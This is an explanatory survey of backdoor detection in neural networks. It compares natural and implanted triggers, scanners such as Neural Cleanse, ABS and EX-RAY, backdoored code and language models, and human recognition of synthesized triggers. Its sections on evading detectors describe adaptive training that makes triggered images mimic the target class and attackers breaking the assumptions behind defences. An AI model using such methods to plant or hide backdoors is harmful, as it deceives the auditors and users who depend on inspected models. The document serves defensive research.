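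But this comparison doesn't show that a search of the poisoned model would miss the backdoor. The attacker chose the size of the implanted patch, and a small part of it may be enough to activate the backdoor. In one of its own test models, Neural Cleanse returned a pattern one-eleventh the size of the implanted trigger. The natural and implanted patches also come from different models. Still, the example shows that a small pattern isn't proof of an attack, even if it works on almost every image.

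Natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time. When they retrained one model with different settings, the triggers still worked roughly 50% of the time or more. They suspect that models trained on the same images learn the same superficial features, which make them vulnerable to the same triggers.

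### When a natural trigger causes a false alarm

A clean model can contain many natural triggers without being flagged by a scanner. Neural Cleanse compares the labels with one another, so if every label has a natural trigger of about the same size, none stands out. A false alarm requires one label to be easier to reach than the rest, but the difference doesn't have to be large. If the smallest pattern in the earlier ten-label example had 45 pixels instead of 14, its anomaly index would still be about 3.9, and Neural Cleanse would flag the model even if it were clean.

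Detectors seem to rarely mistake clean models trained on ordinary photographs for backdoored ones. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues scanned 65 clean CIFAR-10 models in *Universal Soldier* (2023). Neural Cleanse flagged none and TABOR flagged one. In 50 of those models, the patterns that Neural Cleanse found had an average size of 51.59, compared with about 9 for the target labels of models with an implanted 2×2 or 3×3 square. A clean label would therefore be mistaken for a backdoored one only if an exceptionally small pattern could make the model predict it.

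Scanners did much worse in the second round of the TrojAI competition. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from implanted ones. Most teams scored no higher than 0.80 on a standard measure of how well a scanner separates backdoored models from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

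The models in that round classified artificial traffic signs, each a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle, pasted onto street scenes. Some classes looked very similar. In clean model 123, two were blue octagons that differed only in their small central symbols. When ABS searched for a pattern that would turn one sign into the other, it produced something like the second sign's symbol. This was a reasonable result, but the pattern was as small as an implanted trigger, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

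Liu and colleagues looked for triggers that move images from one particular class to another, as well as triggers that work on every class. A model with 25 classes has 600 pairs of classes, counting each direction separately, and a single pair of near-identical signs could be enough for a false alarm. False alarms can also happen with photographs. They show a 25×25 patch that makes a clean ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another bird. The patch looks like a junco's eyes and beak.

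The polygons that the TrojAI attackers used as triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a scanner that looked only for tiny patterns would miss some of them. But a 3,200-pixel pattern can also contain most of what distinguishes one sign from another. As Liu and colleagues raised the largest trigger size that ABS could consider from 400 pixels to 3,200, the number of clean models it wrongly flagged grew to more than 400 of 552.

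These results are compatible with the low false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, because a small square implanted in a model with ten fairly distinct classes is much easier to activate than any natural feature. That advantage disappears when the classes resemble each other or the implanted trigger is large. An auditor can check how similar the classes are but cannot know how large a trigger an attacker might have used.

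### Why the search may prefer a natural feature

Trigger reconstruction can also return a natural feature when the model does have a backdoor. For example, Neural Cleanse often returned an airplane wing from the ABS developers' model, whose implanted trigger was a yellow rectangle. Xu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the search's bias toward smaller patterns, which means it may return the wing if the wing and the rectangle are close in size.

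Suppose a convincing wing takes 50 pixels. If the attacker implanted a 9-pixel square, the square is the better solution because it is smaller. If the attacker implanted a 100-pixel shape and the backdoor needs at least 60 of those pixels, the wing is better, and a perfect search will return it. The auditor then has a pattern that reliably produces the target label in a backdoored model but has nothing to do with the backdoor.

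Size doesn't explain all the failures that Xu and colleagues observed. Neural Cleanse missed five of the 50 models with a 2×2 square and two of the 50 with a 3×3 square, while TABOR missed five and three. Xu and colleagues believe the searches had captured features of the class, and they give one example. But patterns for clean labels were several times larger than those for backdoored ones, so a search that had found both a class feature and the square would have kept the square. The failed searches probably never reached the square from their random starting points. Both methods missed the smaller square slightly more often, even though its size should have favored it, but a difference of two or three models could easily be chance.

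Universal Soldier for Backdoor detection (USB) starts with no perturbation and goes through a few hundred images one at a time. If an image does not yet get the target label, USB finds the smallest further change that would produce it and adds that change to a shared perturbation. Once the perturbation works on 60% of the images, USB splits it into a mask and a pattern and refines them much as Neural Cleanse does. The idea is that changes that give many images the target label will tend to use the backdoor's shortcut, if there is one.

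In one model with a backdoor for class 0, USB's pattern for that class had a size of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other classes. USB missed two of the 100 models with implanted squares, while Neural Cleanse missed seven. But USB's patterns were not smaller than Neural Cleanse's, averaging 12.02 for the 3×3 square compared with 8.89. Its better detection therefore probably came from starting the search in a more useful place, which supports the optimistic view that some mismatches are faults in the search. Changing the starting point doesn't help, however, when the natural feature is the smaller pattern.

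### Natural triggers and universal adversarial perturbations

USB searches for backdoors with a method designed to produce universal adversarial perturbations, which exist in ordinary networks. One could ask whether "natural trigger" is just a new name for these perturbations. Tao and colleagues distinguish the two on the grounds that universal perturbations lack a chosen target label, but Xu and colleagues added one by changing one step of the original algorithm. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes universal perturbations as optimising the same loss as Neural Cleanse. When both searches aim at the same label, they differ mainly in how they limit the size of the change.

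Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, distinguish universal perturbations from natural triggers by their origin. They describe a universal perturbation as an artificial pattern optimised to exploit a model's sensitivity, which need not resemble anything in the training data. A natural trigger comes from a real feature of that data that the model has learned to use as a shortcut. On this account, searching for a trigger only reveals a weakness that was already there.

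Chen and colleagues tested the idea on language models that process computer code for tasks such as spotting security flaws and summarising what a function does. The triggers were variable or method names made of several word fragments. For example, renaming one variable "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made the CodeBERT model classify flawed code as safe. The researchers ran 44 tests, covering five models and 12 target outputs.

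Researchers studying code models conclude that natural triggers are widespread, but many of the triggers they found hardly worked. In flaw detection, natural triggers succeeded between 2.84% and 73.82% of the time, while implanted triggers came close to 100%. In the 32 tests of summarising or repairing code, no natural trigger succeeded more than 22.43% of the time, and about half succeeded less than 5% of the time. The evidence that clean models contain strong triggers is much better for image classifiers than for these code models.

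To test where the triggers came from, Chen and colleagues checked whether they contained words that appeared unusually often with the target output in the training data. Every CodeBERT trigger they examined for code search and code summarising contained at least one. One such trigger, "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", was meant to push code up the results of searches that mention "file". With the full trigger, the code appeared on average about 31% of the way down the results. Without "filename", it fell to about 41%. Removing words that lacked an unusual association with the target output generally made less difference.

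This is good evidence that the training data contributed to the triggers, but it doesn't clearly distinguish them from universal perturbations. When Chen and colleagues used the five most strongly associated words as a trigger, it worked only slightly better than five random words. The combination of words matters a great deal, and the search finds it by optimising against the model, as it would for a universal perturbation.

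The associated words also tend to be the target words themselves. For example, the trigger for changing "write" to "read" in a summary was "portion_Answer_Read_Read_READ". A model that mentions reading when a name contains "read" three times is not obviously making a mistake, and this trigger changed the model's summary only 8.33% of the time. Chen and colleagues accept that the line between a legitimate feature and a natural trigger is sometimes unclear. They say the danger is a model's abnormal reliance on a feature, but they don't establish how much reliance is normal.

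Natural triggers and universal perturbations are better understood as overlapping categories. A junco's beak is plainly a feature of the training data, invisible noise looks like an artificial perturbation, and many reconstructed patterns fall somewhere in between. An auditor without the training data can't tell where a pattern came from. The sceptical argument doesn't depend on a pattern's origin, because both kinds can occur in a model that nobody has poisoned.

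### Why a natural trigger may still be worth reporting

A scanner that finds a natural trigger in a clean model wrongly flags the model as tampered with, but it may have found a real weakness. Tao and colleagues argue that natural and implanted backdoors are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit both. Someone with a copy of the clean model and a few sample images can run the same search as the auditor, then use the resulting patch without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues say that methods developed to find sabotage can also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws, such as a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

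The claim that natural triggers are "equally dangerous" is too strong as a general rule. The natural triggers in code models were much weaker than implanted ones, and a trigger that replaces half of an image gives an attacker little more than a different photograph would. The claim is reasonable for a small patch that works on more than 90% of images, because for a user who needs the model to resist tampering, it matters little whether the trigger was implanted or learned from clean data.

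Developers can also reduce the weakness. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on images carrying natural patch triggers, generating new ones throughout training. The success rate of newly searched patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy dropped from 93.07% to 91.04%. The attack still succeeded every time when it replaced half of the image. Chen and colleagues trained code models to ignore the triggers they had found. For the most vulnerable model, this cut the average success rate in flaw detection from 68.1% to 1.2%. They tested the repair with triggers from the same search that had guided it, and they acknowledge that it doesn't directly protect against triggers the search missed.

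Liu and colleagues still think it matters which kind of trigger a scanner has found. They say a user can keep a model with natural triggers and take precautions, but should not use one that somebody has deliberately backdoored. They also argue that nobody should blame a developer because a model confuses two similar birds. The remedies differ too. A natural trigger may call for better training data, or may reflect a similarity between classes that retraining cannot remove. An auditor who finds a small, effective pattern can report the weakness on that evidence alone, but needs more evidence before accusing the supplier of planting it.

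## Whether an implanted trigger can be told from a natural one

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor who has found a small, effective pattern can tell from the way the model processes it whether it was implanted. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, hold that a network processes implanted and natural triggers differently. In their view, an implanted trigger makes the model choose the target class because of features that the class does not have, as when a butterfly in a picture of a cat makes the model answer "bird", while a natural trigger works because it contains features of the target class. Khaddaj and colleagues hold that an investigator cannot distinguish the two without assuming something about the training data or the attack.

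### What EX-RAY compares

Liu and colleagues built a tool called EX-RAY to tell implanted triggers from natural ones. EX-RAY starts with a trigger that a scanner such as ABS has already reconstructed. This trigger makes the model classify images of a victim class V as a target class T. EX-RAY also needs a few clean images of both classes.

EX-RAY splits the network at a late layer, whose output consists of many feature maps. Each map records where in the image a learned feature appears. The analysis then has three steps:

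1. **Features that separate the classes:** EX-RAY finds the smallest set of feature maps that, when swapped between images of V and T, also swaps their labels.
2. **Features that the trigger uses:** It repeats the search with clean images of V and the same images carrying the reconstructed trigger.
3. **Comparison:** If the two sets largely agree, EX-RAY calls the trigger natural. If they don't, it calls the trigger implanted.

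Liu and colleagues use a face-recognition model to explain the swap. If exchanging the noses in photographs of two people makes the model exchange their names, the nose belongs in the set. Exchanging the mouths too would work, but it is unnecessary, so the search leaves the mouths out.

In symbols, g is the part of the network before the split and h is the part after it. The search looks for the smallest mask M that meets both of these conditions:

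h(M · g(x_V) + (1 − M) · g(x_T)) = V

h(M · g(x_T) + (1 − M) · g(x_V)) = T

Each mask value lies between 0 and 1, and a value between the two mixes the feature maps instead of exchanging them completely.

The test is symmetric, copying features in both directions, because a trigger can turn V into T by hiding V's features without adding many of T's. Copying only T's features into images of V would miss this. In one clean TrojAI model, ABS found a pattern that resembled the symbol on the target sign. When Liu and colleagues copied features in only one direction, the masks for the classes and for the trigger shared just one feature map, while the symmetric masks shared many.

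Call the mask for the classes M₁ and the mask for the trigger M₂. EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

In a hypothetical network with five feature maps, M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5). A trigger with the mask (0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.6) shares 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 with M₁. Both masks add up to 1.5, so the overlap is 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93, and EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. A trigger with the mask (1, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.2) shares only 0.2 with M₁, which gives an overlap of about 0.13, so EX-RAY classifies it as implanted.

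When the overlap is too small, EX-RAY tests each mask in place of the other. It still classifies the trigger as natural if the labels swap more than 80% of the time. It reports a model as clean if it classifies every trigger the scanner found as natural.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed backdoors

Liu and colleagues let ABS search for fairly large triggers so it would miss few backdoors, then used EX-RAY to remove the false alarms. The table shows how many models remained flagged. The TrojAI attackers used either coloured polygons or photographic filters as triggers.

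| Models and triggers | Backdoored models flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
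| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| TrojAI round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms, but it also removed up to 30% of the correct detections. For the round 2 polygons, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 54% to 91%. But EX-RAY also cleared 56 backdoored models that ABS had caught, which is a serious drawback for an auditor whose main fear is sabotage. The results were similar with Neural Cleanse, where false alarms fell from 332 to 73 and correct detections from 180 to 127.

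These results are good evidence that the two kinds of trigger usually differ inside the network. The difference doesn't seem to depend on EX-RAY's exact test. A simpler method, which picks out the neurons that matter most to the output and compares their activity, classified 84.7% of the round 2 polygon and clean models correctly, compared with 88.3% for EX-RAY. But polygons and filters generally have little to do with the sign the attacker chose as the target, so the results apply to attackers who choose a trigger unrelated to the target class.

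An implanted trigger can look natural. In one attack on CIFAR-10, the trigger combined a car with an aeroplane, and the target label was "bird". ABS reconstructed a pattern with car features such as wheels, and EX-RAY classified it as implanted because it had little in common with birds. In a test on five models with this type of backdoor and 20 clean models, ABS on its own flagged all 25. Adding EX-RAY removed 16 of the 20 false alarms and kept all five correct ones.

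Liu and colleagues also found that implanted triggers were easier to remove. They trained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the trigger that a scanner had found in each. In the backdoored models, the average size of the smallest trigger that still worked grew from 19 to 97 pixels, and accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. In the clean models, it grew only from 25.8 to 60.2 pixels, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Ten models are too few to establish a reliable test of a trigger's origin, but the result fits the idea that natural triggers rely on features the model uses to classify images.

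### When the trigger resembles the target class

EX-RAY failed on a clean TrojAI model whose victim and target signs were nearly identical, down to the symbols in the middle. A small, arbitrary disturbance that resembled neither symbol could make the model classify one sign as the other. Because the trigger's features did not match those that separated the classes, EX-RAY left the false alarm in place.

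EX-RAY made the opposite mistake on a backdoored model, which it classified as clean. The victim and target signs differed mainly in border colour, red on one and white on the other, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY missed the backdoor because the trigger shared so many features with the natural difference between the classes.

An attacker could create such a resemblance on purpose. To test this, Liu and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 model with an 8×8 patch and added a term to the training loss that made triggered images produce internal activity like that of real images of the target class. A weight controlled the term's strength.

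| Weight of the added term | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99% | 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% | 20% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 97% | 65% |

ABS combined with EX-RAY flagged the backdoored model every time, but only by also flagging more and more of the 20 clean models. The attack did not alter those clean models, so the researchers had presumably loosened the detector to keep catching the backdoored one. Liu and colleagues point out that the strongest version of the attack greatly reduced the backdoored model's accuracy. At a weight of 10, however, accuracy fell very little, and the detector already wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean models.

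This attack requires control over training, not just the ability to poison the data. A supplier who trains the model has that control, and may be the party under suspicion.

### Why the training data may not settle it either

Khaddaj and colleagues begin with robust statistics, which many backdoor defences draw on. Suppose that most points in a data set follow a known bell curve and an adversary has added a few more. A statistician who knows the curve can calculate how rarely a genuine point should lie far from the middle and treat any excess as suspect. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so there is no way to calculate how many pictures of cats should contain a hat.

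The hats Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto cats, for example, could pass for hats the cats really wore. There is no principled basis for a detector to flag those hats but ignore the tennis ball, or a background that happens to correlate with one class.

The paper argues from examples and doesn't prove that detection is impossible. Its theorems concern a detection method that comes later. The argument also concerns people who can inspect the training images. An auditor with only the weights is in a worse position, because training computes the weights from those images and can't add information about where the images came from.

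Khaddaj and colleagues also point out that an attacker can violate the assumptions behind existing defences. Some defences rely on poisoned images forming a separate cluster in the network's internal features, so an attacker can make those images' features resemble those of clean images. Another defence relies on poisoned images not helping the model classify clean ones, which may not hold if the attacker leaves the labels correct.

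EX-RAY fits this pattern. It assumes that the implanted trigger does not use the features that separate the victim class from the target class, and the red polygon violated this assumption. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. EX-RAY can separate the triggers in most TrojAI models because its assumption holds in most of them, and Khaddaj and colleagues never claim that detection fails when a suitable assumption holds.

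### Treating the backdoor as the strongest feature

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues prefer is that the implanted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength by how much one more example of it changes the model. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains k other images with it. The margin is the model's score for the image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength is:

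s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For example, suppose 200 training images with a red square raise the margin on such images from −4 to 6. Each image adds 10/200 = 0.05 on average. If 200 images with visible sky raise the margin on sky images from 2 to 3, each adds 0.005 on average, so the square is ten times as strong.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature by appealing to the attacker's aims. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the implanted one. They also reason that an effective trigger must fail when no training images carry it and succeed when many do, so its strength must be high at some point in between. That is true, but it doesn't show that the trigger is stronger than every other feature.

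To find the poisoned images, they trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. For every image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its margin from which images were in the training set. Poisoned images raise one another's margins, so the method searches for groups of images with a large mutual influence. It removes the images that appear in these groups most often, usually 10% of the data set, and trains a new model on the rest.

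Before the removal, the implanted triggers in eight attacks succeeded between 16% and 99% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, the defence that assumes poisoned images don't help with clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks. In the other two, where the attacker had kept the correct labels and added only the trigger, the triggers still succeeded 9.90% and 26.07% of the time.

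The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in one experiment, where 5% of the images carried the trigger. Even half the data set contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random subsets containing 30% of the data. They had noticed the problem by checking the results against the list of poisoned images, which a real defender would not have.

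These experiments show that the method can clean a poisoned data set, but not that it can tell whether a data set has been poisoned. All eight data sets were poisoned, and the method always removes a fixed share of the images. On a clean data set, it would remove images that share some strong natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, since they describe the task as finding strong features.

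An auditor who has only the weights also cannot use the method. It requires the full training set and enough computing power to retrain on it many thousands of times, which took about a day on 16 graphics cards even for networks that each train in 40 seconds.

### Two data sets that give the same weights

An invented example shows why no analysis of the weights can establish a trigger's origin with certainty. A company trains a vehicle classifier on 50,000 photographs, including 5,000 of buses. In 100 of the bus photographs, a yellow square appears in the bottom left corner. The model learns to output "bus" when the square is present.

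There are two possible histories. In one, an attacker pasted the square into 100 ordinary photographs of buses and left the labels alone. In the other, nobody edited anything. The 100 photographs came from a single depot, where a yellow sign happened to hang in that corner of the camera's view. Suppose that the two data sets match pixel for pixel, and that the company uses the same code, starting weights and order of images. Training then performs the same calculation on the same numbers. If D₁ and D₂ are the data sets and A is the training procedure:

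D₁ = D₂, so A(D₁) = A(D₂)

A scanner given the same weights and the same test images must return the same result for both models, so it will wrongly label either the depot model's trigger as implanted or the edited model's trigger as natural.

EX-RAY would also fail to show whether anyone edited a photograph, because its result depends on whether the yellow square looks like part of the class "bus" in the auditor's sample pictures. If the samples don't include the square, EX-RAY will probably classify it as implanted in both models. If the samples come from the depot, EX-RAY may classify the square as natural in both.

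An exact match between the two data sets would be an extraordinary coincidence, so an auditor could reasonably argue that editing is the likelier explanation. The strength of that argument depends on how often the auditor believes ordinary photographs teach a clean model to respond to such a square. Suppose that 1% of models are backdoored and that 10% of those respond to a yellow square of this kind. Among a million models, 1,000 are then backdoored and respond to the square. If one clean model in 10,000 also learns to respond to it by chance, that adds 99 models, and about 91% of the models that respond are backdoored. If street signs are so common in the photographs that one clean model in 100 learns to respond, that adds 9,900 instead, and the share falls to about 9%.

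The auditor has found the same square in the same weights in both calculations, which differ only in the assumption about how often such squares occur naturally. Khaddaj and colleagues say a defender needs this kind of structural information about the data. Evidence from inside the model, such as a result from EX-RAY, could still shift the probabilities considerably if the auditor expects attackers like those in TrojAI.

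The example shows that whether a trigger was implanted depends on how the training data was produced. The training images themselves wouldn't reveal this here, though an editing log or the original camera files might. The two models are equally easy to fool, but they may not be equally dangerous. Somebody already knows about the yellow square in the edited model and presumably intends to use it, while the weakness in the depot model may go unnoticed for years. How much damage either could cause also depends on what the company uses the classifier for.

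### Language triggers that use ordinary language heads

Evidence from language models gives some support to the view that implanted triggers leave no separate mark. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models' French and German backdoors, each triggered by three Latin words. They examined whether these triggers rely on their own attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, or on heads the model already uses to control its output language.

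To find which heads a trigger uses, they compared text containing the real trigger with text containing a fake one of the same length. They took one head at a time, replaced its output on the fake-trigger text with its average output on real-trigger text, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing a passage that began in French or German with one that began in English. This identified the ten most important heads for each trigger and for each language.

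They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes. Since each list has ten heads, the two lists shared three heads at the lowest value (3/17) and six at the highest (6/14). Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

The shared heads were not a by-product of the poisoning, since the models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, as for French and German. The most strongly shared head also produced similar output for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, although the similarity was weak for French in the smallest model. Switching off the shared heads made German text harder to predict in both cases but had little effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that those models have spare pathways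 for French because they were trained on so much of it.

This finding favours Khaddaj and colleagues, but only for the part of the backdoor that produces the output. Lasnier and colleagues warn that a defence that looks for unusual activity there could miss a trigger that works through ordinary heads. Even the incomplete overlap is not clearly a sign of tampering. In the model with eight billion parameters, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, within the range of 0.33 to 0.67 found for pairs of natural languages. Some overlap was also to be expected, because a trigger that makes the model write French has to engage whatever the model normally uses to write French. The same doubt applies to a backdoor direction measured near a classifier's output.

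The overlap is weaker evidence about how the model recognises the trigger. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the list for the corresponding language. The model also registered the trigger much earlier, within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers. An implanted trigger could be distinguishable from a natural one at this early stage, but Lasnier and colleagues didn't compare it with the way the model recognises a natural cue, such as a familiar French phrase. They also leave open whether backdoors with harmful payloads use existing heads in the same way.

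## Whether people recognise the implanted trigger in synthesized images

An auditor who can't establish where a reconstructed trigger came from may still be able to recognise what it shows. If it looks like a fork, the auditor can test the model on photographs of forks and ask the supplier about them. Recognisability is a looser standard than pixel overlap, because a pattern with the wrong size, position and colours can still look like a fork. But it is useful only if people see the right thing in the image. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by surveying 1,000 people.

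### Twelve triggers and nine methods

Casper and colleagues implanted 12 triggers in a single ResNet-50 network, which could already sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, by retraining it for two passes through partly poisoned data. Each trigger had a randomly chosen target label. Four were patches (a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry) pasted at random positions. Four were styles, which redrew the whole picture to resemble a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain.

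The other four triggers were everyday objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For these, the researchers found training images that already contained the object and changed only the labels, so pictures containing a fork were relabelled "cicada". The patch and style triggers succeeded 82% to 100% of the time, but the object triggers succeeded only 31% to 43% of the time.

The researchers then synthesized images for each target label with nine methods:

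- TABOR, the patch search with extra penalties.
- Four versions of feature visualisation, which builds an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. Two versions used the output neuron for the target label, and two used neurons in the layer before it. In each pair, one version represented the image as a sum of waves (Fourier), and the other used a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (CPPN).
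- Adversarial patches, where the search adjusts a patch's pixels until it works in many positions on many images.
- Two methods in which an image generator draws the patch. One adjusts the generator's internal activity, and the other retrains the generator.
- SNAFUE, which starts from patches drawn by a generator and looks through about 265,000 photographs for those that affect the model's internal features most similarly.

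Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best achieved the method's goal. For each method, 100 people looked at these images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the triggers of each kind.

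| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, adjusted | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
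| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Combining the methods gave the highest average, but it beat the best single method by only two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It also made some triggers harder to recognise. The smiley emoji was identified by 97% of people who saw the CPPN images of the output neuron, but by 70% of those who saw the images from all the methods. For the strawberry, the figures were 69% with the retrained generator and 35% with the combination. Using the best method for each trigger would have given an average of 72%, but an auditor wouldn't know which method to choose.

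A trigger's strength did not reliably predict whether people could recognise it. The style triggers were among the strongest, but people recognised them only 14% of the time on average across the nine separate methods, about the same as guessing. The object triggers were the weakest and the easiest to recognise.

Even a score well above 12.5% doesn't always mean people recognised the trigger. TABOR scored 45% on jellybeans, although Casper and colleagues describe its images as essentially random noise. They suspect the noise happened to look more like the correct option than the alternatives. All 100 people saw the same images, so a misleading resemblance could push many of them towards the same answer. Testing more triggers would help, but asking more people wouldn't fix this.

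### Why an effective image can be unreadable

These searches are designed to get a response from the model, and nothing about that goal requires the result to make sense to a person. In simplified form, most of them maximise:

f_y(x) − λ · R(x)

Here f_y(x) is the model's score for the target label y, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's weight. If λ is zero, the search keeps the highest-scoring patch regardless of how natural it looks. A 64×64 colour patch contains 12,288 numbers, and most combinations of them look like noise, so this patch may well look like noise.

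The implanted trigger might have a low success rate. For example, pictures containing a fork produced the label "cicada" only 30.8% of the time. If some meaningless patch works on half of all images, a search that maximises success will select the patch over a fork.

Constraining the synthesized image can make the trigger easier to recognise. The two visualisations of the output neuron had the same goal and differed mainly in how they represented the image, but the Fourier version scored 12% on patches and the CPPN version 62%. Generators constrain the image more strongly because they were trained to produce things that look like photographs. That probably helped with apples and sandwiches, but not with styles, which change the whole picture and don't fit in a patch.

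Without a constraint of this kind, the search may return a trigger that people can't see, as Abad and colleagues claim of their alternative triggers. An auditor looking at the image would then see no trigger to identify.

A strong constraint can also keep a method from revealing the trigger. SNAFUE can only return photographs from its collection. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four implanted patches to that collection, SNAFUE's top ten included the correct patch for only two of them.

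### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to beat the 49% record in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the four main entries. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks them and credits the first with a new record:

1. **RFLA-Gen2**, by Yun and colleagues, retrains an image generator to draw patches that produce the target label but don't resemble the target class. It also checks which classes the poisoned model confuses with the target more than a clean model does, since these may look like the trigger.
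2. **FEUD**, by Moore and colleagues, synthesizes a patch, uses another model to caption it, and then has a diffusion model redraw the patch with the caption as a guide.
3. **TextCAVs**, by Nicolson, ranks words by how strongly the model associates them with the target label.
4. **Prototype Generation**, by Tagade and Rumbelow, adjusts an image's pixels with few constraints and encourages variety among the results.

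Tagade and Rumbelow chose weak constraints because stronger ones can produce sensible-looking details that don't reflect what the model learned. They also found that maximising the target label's score alone tended to produce stronger features of the target class that obscured implanted triggers. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 penalise resemblance to the target class for a similar reason. This penalty could suppress the trigger itself if an attacker chose one that looked like the target class.

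The entrants knew the 12 triggers, so they could adjust their methods until those triggers appeared in the images. Four more object triggers provided a fairer test, because the organisers kept them secret until the competition ended. Entrants knew the target labels and could use any method, but had to name each trigger without a list of options.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
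|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were correct, although the four triggers had success rates of only 18% to 40%. This is better evidence than the multiple-choice scores that people can name an implanted trigger, but it covers only four objects, and the people guessing were specialists.

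Some of the wrong answers look like natural triggers. Boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel is shaped like a drum, so a clean model could have learned either association from ordinary photographs. A person who reads the synthesized image correctly may still name one of these features instead of the implanted trigger.

The two entries that named all four triggers both compared the poisoned model with a clean one. TextCAVs shows why this helps. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space of numbers. As Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain, a trained linear map h converts CLIP's representation of a word, t, into the features of the model under investigation. The model's sensitivity to that word for label y is then:

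S = w_y · h(t)

Here w_y is the row of final-layer weights for label y. Suppose that, for the label "cicada", the word "wings" scores 1.2 in a poisoned model and 1.1 in a clean one, while "fork" scores 0.9 and 0.1. "Wings" ranks first on the poisoned model's scores alone, but subtracting the clean model's scores leaves 0.1 for "wings" and 0.8 for "fork". The organisers' model had started as a public ImageNet classifier, so a suitable clean model was available, but an auditor with a supplier's own model may not have one.

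TextCAVs avoids unreadable images because it doesn't synthesize any, but it can find a trigger only if someone includes the right word. It also detects associations that nobody implanted. Nicolson and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model on data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a medical device, such as a tube. Of the 50 sentences most strongly linked to collapsed lungs, 44 mentioned a device, compared with 13 for a model trained on the full data.

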